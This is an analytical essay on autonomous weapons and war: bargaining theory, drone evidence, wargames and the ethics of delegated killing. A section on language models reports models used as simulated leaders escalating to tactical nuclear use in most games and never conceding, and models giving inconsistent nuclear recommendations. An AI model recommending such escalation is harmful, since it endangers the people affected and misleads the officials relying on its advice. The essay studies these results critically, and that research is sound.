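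Gartzke expects a weaker enemy to do more than hold out, because it has a reason to attack civilians, leaders or allies away from the battlefield. Destroying machines achieves little, since their owner can replace them, and the owner's choice of machines suggests that it is sensitive to casualties. He cites the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid, whose forces killed 18 Americans and persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu. If the weaker side will not attack civilians or cannot reach them, it may have to concede.

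A war between two robot armies has a similar problem, because the side that loses its robots can refuse to surrender and build new ones. The winner must then offer generous terms, destroy the factories or threaten people. Gartzke cites the Allied bombing campaign of the Second World War as a precedent. Britain and the United States had hoped to avoid the casualties of trench warfare by bombing military targets, but precision bombing proved impractical and they ended up killing very large numbers of civilians.

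He predicts overall that war will become more frequent but less decisive, but elsewhere in the article he suggests that automation will mainly move conflicts to new places rather than change their number. A side that is sure to lose to machines will make concessions, while strong states will use force over issues that were not worth a soldier's life before. For example, an even chance of winning something worth 20 justifies sending machines at a cost of 5, but not soldiers at a cost of 30. Whether the total number of conflicts rises then depends on how many such minor disputes there are, which the theory does not determine.

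Gartzke's argument also gives states a selfish reason to follow the advice to keep people on the battlefield. The state with 100 at stake may do better to spend 30 on soldiers than 5 on machines if the soldiers persuade the enemy to give in. But a state with little at stake has no such reason, and it is the state most likely to fight only because machines let it spend less.

### Unequal and equal rivals

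*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* is more optimistic about threats by a strong state against a weak one, arguing that autonomous weapons increase the existing imbalance and let the strong state make credible threats without costly signals such as tripwires. Tripwires are troops stationed where an attack would kill them and draw their country into war. The weapons have only a small effect between states that can badly damage each other, because a credible threat still requires signals that put soldiers or civilians at risk.

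This seems to contradict Gartzke, who argues that sending machines makes a state's resolve look doubtful. The two arguments are compatible if the target distinguishes between the threats the strong state could make. A state with only 10 at stake can credibly threaten machine strikes in which it would lose 5, because it would still gain overall if they worked, but it cannot credibly threaten an invasion in which it would lose 30. If the strikes alone would hurt the target more than giving in, the target concedes and the strong state doesn't need to prove its resolve. If the target can endure the strikes, it waits to see whether anything worse will follow, and the strong state's resolve is in doubt, as Gartzke argues. He notes that the bombing of Iraq in the first Gulf War did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait.

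Between states of equal strength, most of the losses come from retaliation. Suppose retaliation would inflict losses of 200 on the threatening state, on top of 30 if it sends soldiers or 5 if it sends machines. Replacing the soldiers cuts its total losses from 230 to 205, but both totals exceed the 100 it has at stake, so it would not willingly carry out the threat. An automatic response could still make the threat credible, but by committing the state to act rather than by sparing soldiers.

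Lindsay is less sure that automated war will have low costs. Machines that spare their owner's soldiers can also destroy the enemy's forces more efficiently, which raises the enemy's cost of war and widens the bargaining range. If machines cut A's cost from 45 to 15 but raise B's from 45 to 85, the range widens from 90 to 100. The weapons' effect on the likelihood of war then depends on the losses they inflict as well as those they prevent.

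### Evidence from remotely piloted drones

Remotely piloted drones already let one side attack without exposing its pilots, so they offer the nearest historical test. Gartzke observes that states have fought "drone war" across borders without officially acknowledging it, citing American operations in Pakistan and Yemen. He argues that technologically advanced powers can now start or widen conflicts with relatively little debate at home. His account fits the claim that states use force more often when they risk less, but it doesn't show what the United States would have done without drones.

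Drones reduced the violence when they replaced an invasion, as Wood's argument would suggest, but added to it when the state would otherwise have done nothing. Both can happen at once. Suppose a state that would have invaded in two of ten crises instead uses drones in six, including those two. It uses force three times as often but no longer invades anyone. Whether drones seem to encourage war or prevent it therefore depends on whether one counts attacks or invasions.

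There is some evidence for Gartzke's prediction about civilians. Lindsay cites a 2022 study by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh of drone strikes in Pakistan, and describes its findings as consistent with the idea that militants under drone attack turn to terrorism against civilians. But drone strikes are not randomly assigned. If the United States struck more often where militants were already becoming more dangerous, attacks on civilians could rise after the strikes even if the strikes didn't cause the increase.

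Evidence about leaders is thinner. The book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* notes that many critics expect drones to make politicians too willing to authorise wars, but that these arguments have rested largely on anecdotes. It examines how combat drones change public attitudes, but public support is only one of the things a leader considers. Wargames can test military officers' decisions more directly, but they involve no real deaths or elections.

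The war in Ukraine undermines the premise that machines reduce the human toll of war. Both sides use drones in large numbers, and Lindsay argues that this has worsened the contest of pain and endurance. But both armies still have many people within reach of the drones, so the war does not show what would happen if machines fought only each other. It also does not show whether cheaper machines would have made Russia more or less willing to invade, since Russia sent many soldiers from the start.

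The drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen are poor evidence about war between equal rivals, because the militants there could not retaliate with comparable strikes on the United States. They are also poor evidence about autonomy. A remote pilot is already out of danger, so letting the drone choose its own targets spares few additional lives. Autonomy mainly reduces the number of operators needed and keeps the drone working when the enemy jams its communications link, which could make larger campaigns practical.

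Automation could save far more soldiers' lives on the ground, and Gartzke expects its largest effects there. One is that conquest could become more attractive again. It became less attractive in the twentieth century partly because occupying a country takes so many people. Suppose policing a territory worth 100 uses up 40 of that value. An even chance of winning it is then worth 30, so a state that would lose 40 by fighting does not invade. If patrolling robots reduced the 40 used up by policing to 10, the same chance would be worth 45 and the state would invade, even though its losses from fighting would be unchanged. Drone campaigns provide almost no evidence about this possibility, because aerial drones cannot do occupation work such as running checkpoints.

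## What wargames have found

Rival states have little experience managing a crisis in which both sides have autonomous weapons, so researchers use wargames, exercises in which players make decisions for the sides of a simulated conflict. In the games solved so far, an analyst wrote down the payoffs and worked out what each side would do. In a wargame, the designers write the scenario and usually the list of options, and the players decide what to do. This can reveal what experienced people do with a new weapon and why, including reasons that a modeller left out. But because nobody knows the players' payoffs, a wargame cannot establish that an outcome is an equilibrium.

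Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that how and why players decide matters as well as what they decide, particularly when a game runs only once or twice. Repeating a game is hard because officers and officials have little time to play. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, writes that a researcher would ideally run hundreds of games, but his study has seven. He adds that low stakes and short timelines may make players more willing to take risks than in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also warn that games push players towards action in a way that real crises do not.

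Designers often script the enemy's moves so that every team faces the same events, which makes teams easier to compare. These games measure how people respond to a provocation, but they cannot test predictions about two sides adjusting to each other, because a scripted enemy never adapts.

### Machine speed and unknown algorithms

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) offers some evidence that weapons are dangerous when they respond to each other too fast for people to follow. In its wargame, players decided how much autonomy to give their systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is a form of commitment. The two findings may reflect the trade-off between making threats credible and avoiding accidents. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting an enemy's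 signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

The game is also relevant to Leys's scenario, in which South Korea doubts America's commitment after robots replace American troops. RAND concludes that such a replacement may not look like a weaker commitment, although crewed systems may still deter better. Both can be true because the ally being reassured and the enemy being deterred may judge the same change differently. RAND calls its report exploratory, and a single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether slower human decisions would have prevented it.

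CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2023) seems to contradict RAND. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, ran two crisis exercises in early 2023 and reported that levels of AI capability had "no observable effect on strategy". The 29 participants, all with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green State in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over a small ally of Green's. CSIS scripted all of Purple's moves. In the second round Purple struck the ally with cruise missiles. In the third it attacked Green's own airfields, satellites and warning radars with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

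The CSIS exercises varied what players knew about their rival's advanced AI, not whether the rival had it. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of the AI capabilities of the rival, Purple, while the other knew that Purple had such capabilities but not how it used them. CSIS proposes further games that vary the amount of AI.

Knowing Purple's capabilities made little difference to most choices. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, in how forceful their first response was, or in which parts of Purple's command network they wanted to attack. They also did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the third round, however, the players who knew Purple's capabilities ordered limited strikes, while those who did not know them chose a significantly more aggressive conventional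 response, which they called "escalating to de-escalate".

The third-round difference may be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and even if knowledge had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their answers may not be independent. However, the result fits the bargaining model, in which states that are unsure of each other's strength are more likely to fight.

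CSIS and RAND disagree mostly because they measured different things. In the CSIS exercises, people chose every response, so machines could not escalate before people had time to act. CSIS writes that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but its exercises did not test this. Its players did raise a danger that the formal models leave out. If Green cut Purple's communications, Purple's software would keep giving advice based on outdated information.

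### Losing a machine instead of a crew

A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to use force but may also be slower to retaliate when the enemy destroys a machine. Lin-Greenberg tested the second possibility on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. The aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, who were told that all four people on board had died.

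| | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crewed plane (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed a military recovery operation | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed plane. Seven teams is still a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg uses them mainly to study the players' reasons. People on the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still wanted to respond to the attack. They worried about America's reputation about as often as the other teams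 did, and proposed measures such as fighter escorts, threats of sanctions and a show of force.

Unlike the drone, the crewed plane had people on board, and they died. Lin-Greenberg separated these two factors in a survey of 158 American officers. On average, they recommended milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot survived. He also cites two incidents from 2015. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

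Restraint after a loss may encourage more attacks. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. If a state hypothetically retaliated for 80% of attacks on its crewed aircraft and 10% of attacks on its drones, eight times as many attacks on drones would provoke the same number of retaliatory strikes. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a later talk, reports that Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

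Sending an uncrewed system may also be a weak signal of resolve if nobody would fight over its loss. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes another exercise, in which participants could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar characteristics. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", though many teams asked to send both. The preference for the crewed bomber supports Gartzke's argument that soldiers reveal resolve, and it fits RAND's view that crewed systems may deter better.

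*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) also found that players treated machines as expendable. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game to a fight between an American and a Russian company of ground troops. Participants played one baseline game and one with AI-enabled vehicles. They used robotic combat vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. Remotely operated vehicles were at a disadvantage compared with both autonomous and crewed ones because the enemy could easily exploit their weaknesses.

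That disadvantage gives a commander the same reason to delegate as jamming did in the opening example. But Tarraf and colleagues wrote the vehicles' vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the game is better evidence of how players use vehicles that can be jammed than of how vulnerable real ones will be.

### Who chooses the target and who fires

Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, and none of his teams had to decide how much authority to give a machine. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put that decision to 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. Working in 48 teams, they played deputy cabinet officials advising the American president. *AI GONE AWRY Game*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, gives dates from August 2023 to November 2024 for what appears to be the same game, which suggests that collecting such a sample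 can take more than a year.

The scenario is a standoff near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Chinese maritime militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. The group's crews are overworked, and its existing defences cannot react fast enough. The navy has a new AI system that links all the ships' defences and can either fire on its own or leave the decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes the system 25% to 30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

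Teams could choose any number of seven orders, three of which set the division of labour between people and the AI system.

| Order | Who chooses the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | AI system | AI system |
| Manual firing control | AI system | Person |
| Human control | Person | Person |

The system is an autonomous weapon only when it fires automatically, because manual firing control keeps a human in the loop. The remaining orders allowed fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group, or told crews to hold fire unless fired upon, to hold fire unless the president approved, or to hold fire at all costs.

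Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Some teams learned that the weapon had assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time in tests, and others 95% to 99% of the time. Some learned that the crew was well trained and had practised in conditions much like the crisis, and others that the training was basic. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on the experts' orders.

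Going by the strike example, accuracy should have a large effect, because the commander there would let the drone attack alone at the higher figure but keep the fallible operator or hold fire at the lower one. The experts may not have reasoned like that commander, or the game may have been too small to detect the effect. If 24 teams received each accuracy figure and half of one group chose automatic fire, about four-fifths of the other group would have had to choose it for the difference to be clearly significant.

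The accuracy figure was also hard to use. A system that is right 85% of the time might miss real attacks, fire at harmless boats or do both, and a commander who fears one error more than the other needs to know which to expect. The briefing's emphasis on speed may have mattered too, because a team that expected crews to react too late had a reason to accept even a mediocre system. Another team might have kept a person in control on principle, however accurate the system was. Any of these could explain the same result.

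Lamparth and colleagues concentrate on differences between groups. Their comparisons do not provide an estimate of how many experts would remove human approval.

In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the system, whatever the team had advised. A destroyer in the network had then fired on militia boats, causing many Chinese casualties. Some teams heard that China was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Others heard that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. This time the treatment did affect the experts' recommendations.

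The game does not show whether delegation causes escalation, because a team that refused to use the weapon faced the same accident as one that had chosen automatic fire. Every team also had to respond to deaths caused by a machine, so the game offers no comparison with the same deaths caused by a sailor. Lin-Greenberg varied whether a machine or a crew was lost, but not whether a machine or a person did the shooting. It therefore remains unclear whether experts treat a machine's mistake as an accident more readily than a sailor's.

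### Language models in the experts' seats

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team of six, including its discussion. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment. The table compares the models' actions with the experts'. An action counts as a match if the model and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they took it.

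| Player | Matching actions (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Counting how often each model matched the experts treats every action as equally important, which hides some dangerous differences. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it also ordered fire at nearby Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than the other two models. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the new AI weapon choose targets while a person decided whether to fire.

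Including the president's priorities in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to order fire at Chinese vessels and to choose automatic fire, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It also made GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the orders to hold fire. The models may have been following the first two priorities, which were to protect American lives and ships.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports the opposite difference between people and AI in another Taiwan Strait game. The people repeatedly tried to escalate, while an AI in the role of the National Security Council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The AI failed to answer some prompts fully and ignored specific questions, so some of its restraint might reflect incomplete answers.

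The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Lamparth and colleagues code a very broad range of actions as "aggressive". They include defending, gathering foreign intelligence, preserving the status quo, and even the order that leaves both targeting and firing to people. An AI that played defensively in the National Security Institute game could have scored as aggressive in theirs. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is subjective and use it only to compare players within their own game.

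Neither result suggests that language models can replace human players. Lamparth and colleagues described all the players on some simulated teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths, but found no significant difference in what the teams chose. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when instructed to. A wargame is supposed to show how different commanders would use a weapon, but these models behaved almost the same way whichever commander they simulated. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two newer ones produced better discussions.

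### Language models as national leaders

Wargames in which language models play the leaders on both sides are tests of machine leaders, not of autonomous weapons. In an early example, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others (2024), the models led several invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

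In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

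At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear attack, according to Panda and Reddie. No model made a concession or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Win rates changed greatly when games had a deadline, though each rate is based on only a few games. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

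Panda and Reddie suggest that the models escalate partly because their training texts contain a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat games between models as evidence about human leaders.

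League and Dawson suspect the rules of the game instead. In their own simulation, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson cannot tell whether the goals or the format explains why their results differ from those in *AI Arms and Influence*. The effect of deadlines in Payne's games suggests that the scenario matters, but it does not rule out an influence from training.

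The larger test by Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23%. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

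Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it, and a 9% chance per decision would be enough to reach 95%. The decisions were not independent, because each leader reacted to what the other had done. A single question cannot capture that kind of escalation, and the accidents in Payne's games could add to it. His tournament had no human players, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%.

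Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's recommendations depended on which country it was advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea. Three did so more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. When only the order of the options changed, all five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts. A government that consulted such a model once could therefore get a recommendation that the same model would not repeat.

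## What the models can say about the ethics of delegated killing

Wargames record what experts do with an autonomous weapon, and equilibrium models show what players with given aims would do, but neither shows what they ought to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Arguments about autonomous weapons often do the same. Even if adversaries will certainly remove the human from the decision to kill, it does not follow that Britain may do so too. That conclusion needs a moral premise, such as that a state may do whatever it must to keep up with its enemies.

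### Three claims about one strike

In the jamming game, the brigade commander lets the swarm choose its targets because the enemy jams the radio link. The equilibrium supports the claim that the commander will delegate. People easily confuse this with the claim that delegating has better consequences than not delegating, or that it is permissible, meaning that the commander wrongs nobody by doing it.

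Suppose the only alternative to delegation under jamming is to bring the swarm home, and the swarm kills two villagers on average if it attacks. (The numbers in this and the following examples are illustrative.) If the tanks were about to shell a village and kill five people, attacking saves three civilian lives on balance. If the tanks were retreating and would have harmed no civilians, attacking kills two and saves none. Delegation has better consequences than recall in the first case and worse in the second, but the commander's payoffs, and therefore the equilibrium, are the same in both.

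Saving three lives on balance does not make the strike permissible either. The two villagers who die may not be among the five who would have died otherwise. Many ethicists accept the doctrine of double effect, which allows an attacker to cause foreseen but unintended harm if the harm is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The strike might pass that test if the commander is defending the valley, but an invader's aim is not legitimate, and the payoff table does not show which side is invading.

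Likewise, proving that delegation is wrong would not show that armies will refrain from it. But moral arguments usually have factual premises, and researchers can use a model to test some of them. For example, someone who thinks a commander is justified in delegating only if fewer civilians die needs to know whether fewer will die once the operator and the enemy have adjusted their behavior.

### How a moral view enters a model

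Suppose a commander must destroy an enemy rocket battery among scattered farms. All three methods in the table destroy it every time. Waiting for approval gets soldiers killed because the rockets keep firing.

| Method | Own soldiers killed in ten attacks | Civilians killed in ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry raid | 30 | 5 |
| Drone with an operator's approval | 10 | 12 |
| Drone alone | 0 | 20 |

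These facts support different advice depending on the moral view the modeller adds.

| Moral view | Advice |
|---|---|
| Every death counts equally | Drone alone |
| A civilian's death counts twice as much as a soldier's | Drone with approval |
| A civilian's death counts four times as much | Infantry raid |
| No method may kill more than one civilian per attack on average | Infantry raid |
| A person must decide on each attack, and every death counts equally | Drone with approval |

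Giving civilian lives extra weight and setting a limit on civilian deaths can both favour the raid, but they can lead to different choices when the facts change. If the raid killed 40 soldiers instead of 30, a commander who counts civilians four times as much as soldiers would switch to the drone with approval. A commander who accepts the limit would still choose the raid, because the limit applies however many soldiers the drone would save.

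Modellers sometimes write such a limit as an infinite penalty, which works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Every method has some chance of killing a civilian, so if one civilian death is infinitely bad, the expected payoff of every method is infinitely bad and the model cannot rank them. Even for an absolute prohibition, the modeller has to set a numerical threshold for how much risk violates it.

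A moral view can also enter a model as a rule chosen before the case arises. Suppose the deaths among the farms are as in the table, but in a crowded town ten attacks would kill 60 people if the drone acts alone and 30 if it needs approval. A commander who can always tell farms from towns should use the drone alone only among the farms. But if half the attacks are in towns, and the commander wrongly sends the drone alone in one town attack out of ten, the average is 26.5 deaths per ten attacks, compared with 26 under a rule that always requires approval. The rule saves lives overall even though it forbids the less deadly method whenever the battery is among farms.

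### Four positions on permissibility

The most developed attempt to program moral limits into a weapon comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed that autonomous systems could eventually act more humanely than soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes an "ethical governor" that checks every attack before the robot carries it out. The governor permits an attack only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition from the law of war applies and the rules of engagement require the attack. It weighs options only after an attack passes these tests, searching for the weapon, aim and release point that are likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The robot holds fire if no option is proportionate.

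In one simulation by Arkin and colleagues, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. Its ordinary software chose to fire, but the governor stopped it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The case for such a machine is that it would feel no anger or desire for revenge, could combine data from more sensors than a soldier can, and could move closer to an uncertain target instead of shooting first. However, Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, which they acknowledge was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The simulation shows that software can apply a rule once it has recognised a cemetery, but recognising the cemetery is much harder.

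Arkin and colleagues also give the robot a variable called guilt, which disables its more destructive weapons as it rises and disables every weapon at 100. In their example, a drone predicts no harm to civilians, but its bomb kills two and badly damages a building. The drone's guilt rises to 57.75. The deaths themselves add only 1.5 points, and the rest come from the gap between the prediction and the result. A death among friendly troops has infinite weight, so a single one would disable every weapon. The formula also reduces guilt when the mission is more important. They describe the weights as placeholders, but whoever chose the real ones would have to decide how a civilian's death compares with a soldier's.

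A game model can test whether an autonomous weapon would reduce civilian deaths when the enemy knows its rules. Suppose the enemy loses 4 points if a drone hits one of its units and 1 point if it moves the unit into a cemetery. If drones always attack in the open and never fire at cemeteries, the unit hides in the cemetery. It would stay in the open only if drones attacked cemeteries more than three-quarters of the time. The model predicts that if a weapon can never fire on certain places, soldiers will hide there. It cannot settle whether the army may then fire on the cemetery, or whether obeying the law is enough to make a killing morally permissible.

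In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser argues that a commander may not order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that does nothing for a justified mission. If a machine can do the job equally well, the commander has a duty to use it. Few people would object when the machine is a bomb-disposal robot. But Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots are already out of danger. His principle therefore supports removing the operator's approval only when waiting for it puts soldiers at risk and the machine is no worse in other respects. The battery example meets the first condition but not the second, because the drone alone spares ten soldiers but kills eight more civilians than the drone with approval.

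Models can estimate how many soldiers a machine would spare, and whether sparing them makes leaders readier to fight. They cannot determine how to weigh the lives of ten soldiers against those of eight civilians. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, calls the case for sparing troops compelling but incomplete. He argues that the psychological burden of killing has restrained soldiers, so a force that kills without hesitation may lose a reason to stop. This claim is partly empirical, and a model could include hesitation as something that prevents bad strikes. But if hesitation prevented none, the remaining claim would be the moral one that someone ought to feel the burden of killing, which a model could not test by counting strikes.

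Peter Asaro objects that nobody judges the killing. *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) argues that the law of war presupposes that a human being considers whether lethal force is justified, and compares this with the human judgment that a fair trial requires. A prisoner convicted by an accurate program could still complain that no one had considered the case. Filler summarizes a related argument from dignity, which holds that a machine reduces its victim to a data point and turns the killing into an administrative procedure. He also reports the reply that fewer and less cruel deaths may outweigh the indignity.

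The checking game bears on Asaro's argument because it predicts when a rule requiring approval will produce a signature without judgment. The victim is then no better off in the respect that matters to Asaro. But the game cannot determine whether death by algorithm is an additional wrong. If it is, giving that wrong a small weight can change which option the model favors. When every death counts equally, the drone alone has an advantage of two lives in ten attacks, and treating each of its 20 civilian deaths as a tenth worse would cancel that advantage. Someone who regards dignity as a right would object to giving it a weight at all. They would also have to explain why a gunner who shells a map coordinate, without seeing anyone there, shows the victims more respect.

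Strawser later co-wrote an argument against autonomous weapons with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. In their 2015 article, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, they imagine a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets and obeys every rule. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does, because he kills for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon, however accurate it becomes, does not act for the right reasons either, because it has no moral reasons at all.

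Game theory can barely represent this difference. Payoffs summarise what a player would choose, so a decent soldier and a racist who make the same choices in every situation have the same payoffs. A model can distinguish them only if they would act differently in some circumstance, such as when nobody is watching. That is part of the worry, since a commander has good reason to avoid a soldier whose restraint depends on supervision, but the rest concerns motive alone. Filler replies that rifles and missiles never had intentions either, and that the relevant reasons are those of the person who authorises the attack. This is convincing when the commander has chosen a particular formation of tanks, but less so when the weapon searches a large area for hours and attacks something the commander had no specific reason to destroy.

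### A dilemma that no program can always solve

Purves and his co-authors also doubt that anyone can write moral judgment down as a set of rules. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue mathematically that even a clear moral rule can be impossible for a program to follow in every case.

Their main example concerns a railway switch controlled by software. The engineer who wrote the software has a criminal past but now claims to have reformed. People are working on one of the tracks, which is closed. A robot must decide whether to release the engineer from custody. It should release her if the software will never send a train onto the closed track, whatever signals it receives, and keep her in custody if some sequence of signals would send one there. The robot has the complete code, nothing is random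 and there is only one right choice. Yet no program can make the right choice for all the software she might have written.

The proof depends on a result by Alan Turing about whether programs eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program *A* could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program *A′* that takes any program as input and uses *A* to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code. *A′* then runs for ever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own code, *A′* would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

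The engineer can build the same problem into the switch. She takes any program *B* with a fixed input and writes software that reads *n* signals, runs *B* for *n* steps and sends the train towards the workers only if *B* has stopped by then. The software always answers quickly, but is dangerous exactly when *B* would eventually stop. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. In the military version, drones inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles and may use deadly force only if the code is malicious.

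Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human would do better. A human guard who checked the code by any method that a computer could copy would face the same limit. The guard might judge the engineer's character instead, but that would be a guess, and a robot could guess too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the guard to the robot.

The theorem also leaves many standards unaffected. A robot that has to judge every possible program will sometimes fail, but it can require the engineer to prove that her software is safe, because a computer can always check a finished proof. An honest engineer then has a reason to write software whose safety she can prove. The robot avoids releasing a dangerous engineer, but it may detain an innocent one whose harmless software lacks a proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of autonomous machines provide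 computer-checkable proofs. They also concede that the impossible cases may be rare, and warn that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as mathematically unavoidable.

A simpler case in the same paper is closer to what goes wrong in war. Someone shoots a villain who is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards workers, not knowing that rust has jammed the switch. A person and a robot with the same information would make the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a real decision of this kind, which he made while leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

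Ramos thinks that software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that computers lack the judgment to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His own case shows that human judgment can fail even when every source agrees. Knowing whether it fails less often than a machine's would require error rates for a particular setting, which neither his experience nor the theorem provides.

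### Whether numbers make killing look manageable

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to assigning payoffs to deaths at all. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that game theory and probabilistic reasoning turn ethics into a technical optimisation problem, which reduces the people at risk to data and the decision-maker to a component that administers the calculation. She thinks this separates action from empathy and draws attention towards problems that have solutions, although many moral problems in war do not. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, adds that responsibility means answering to other people, and that an army cannot do so while it treats those it harms as abstract recipients of violence.

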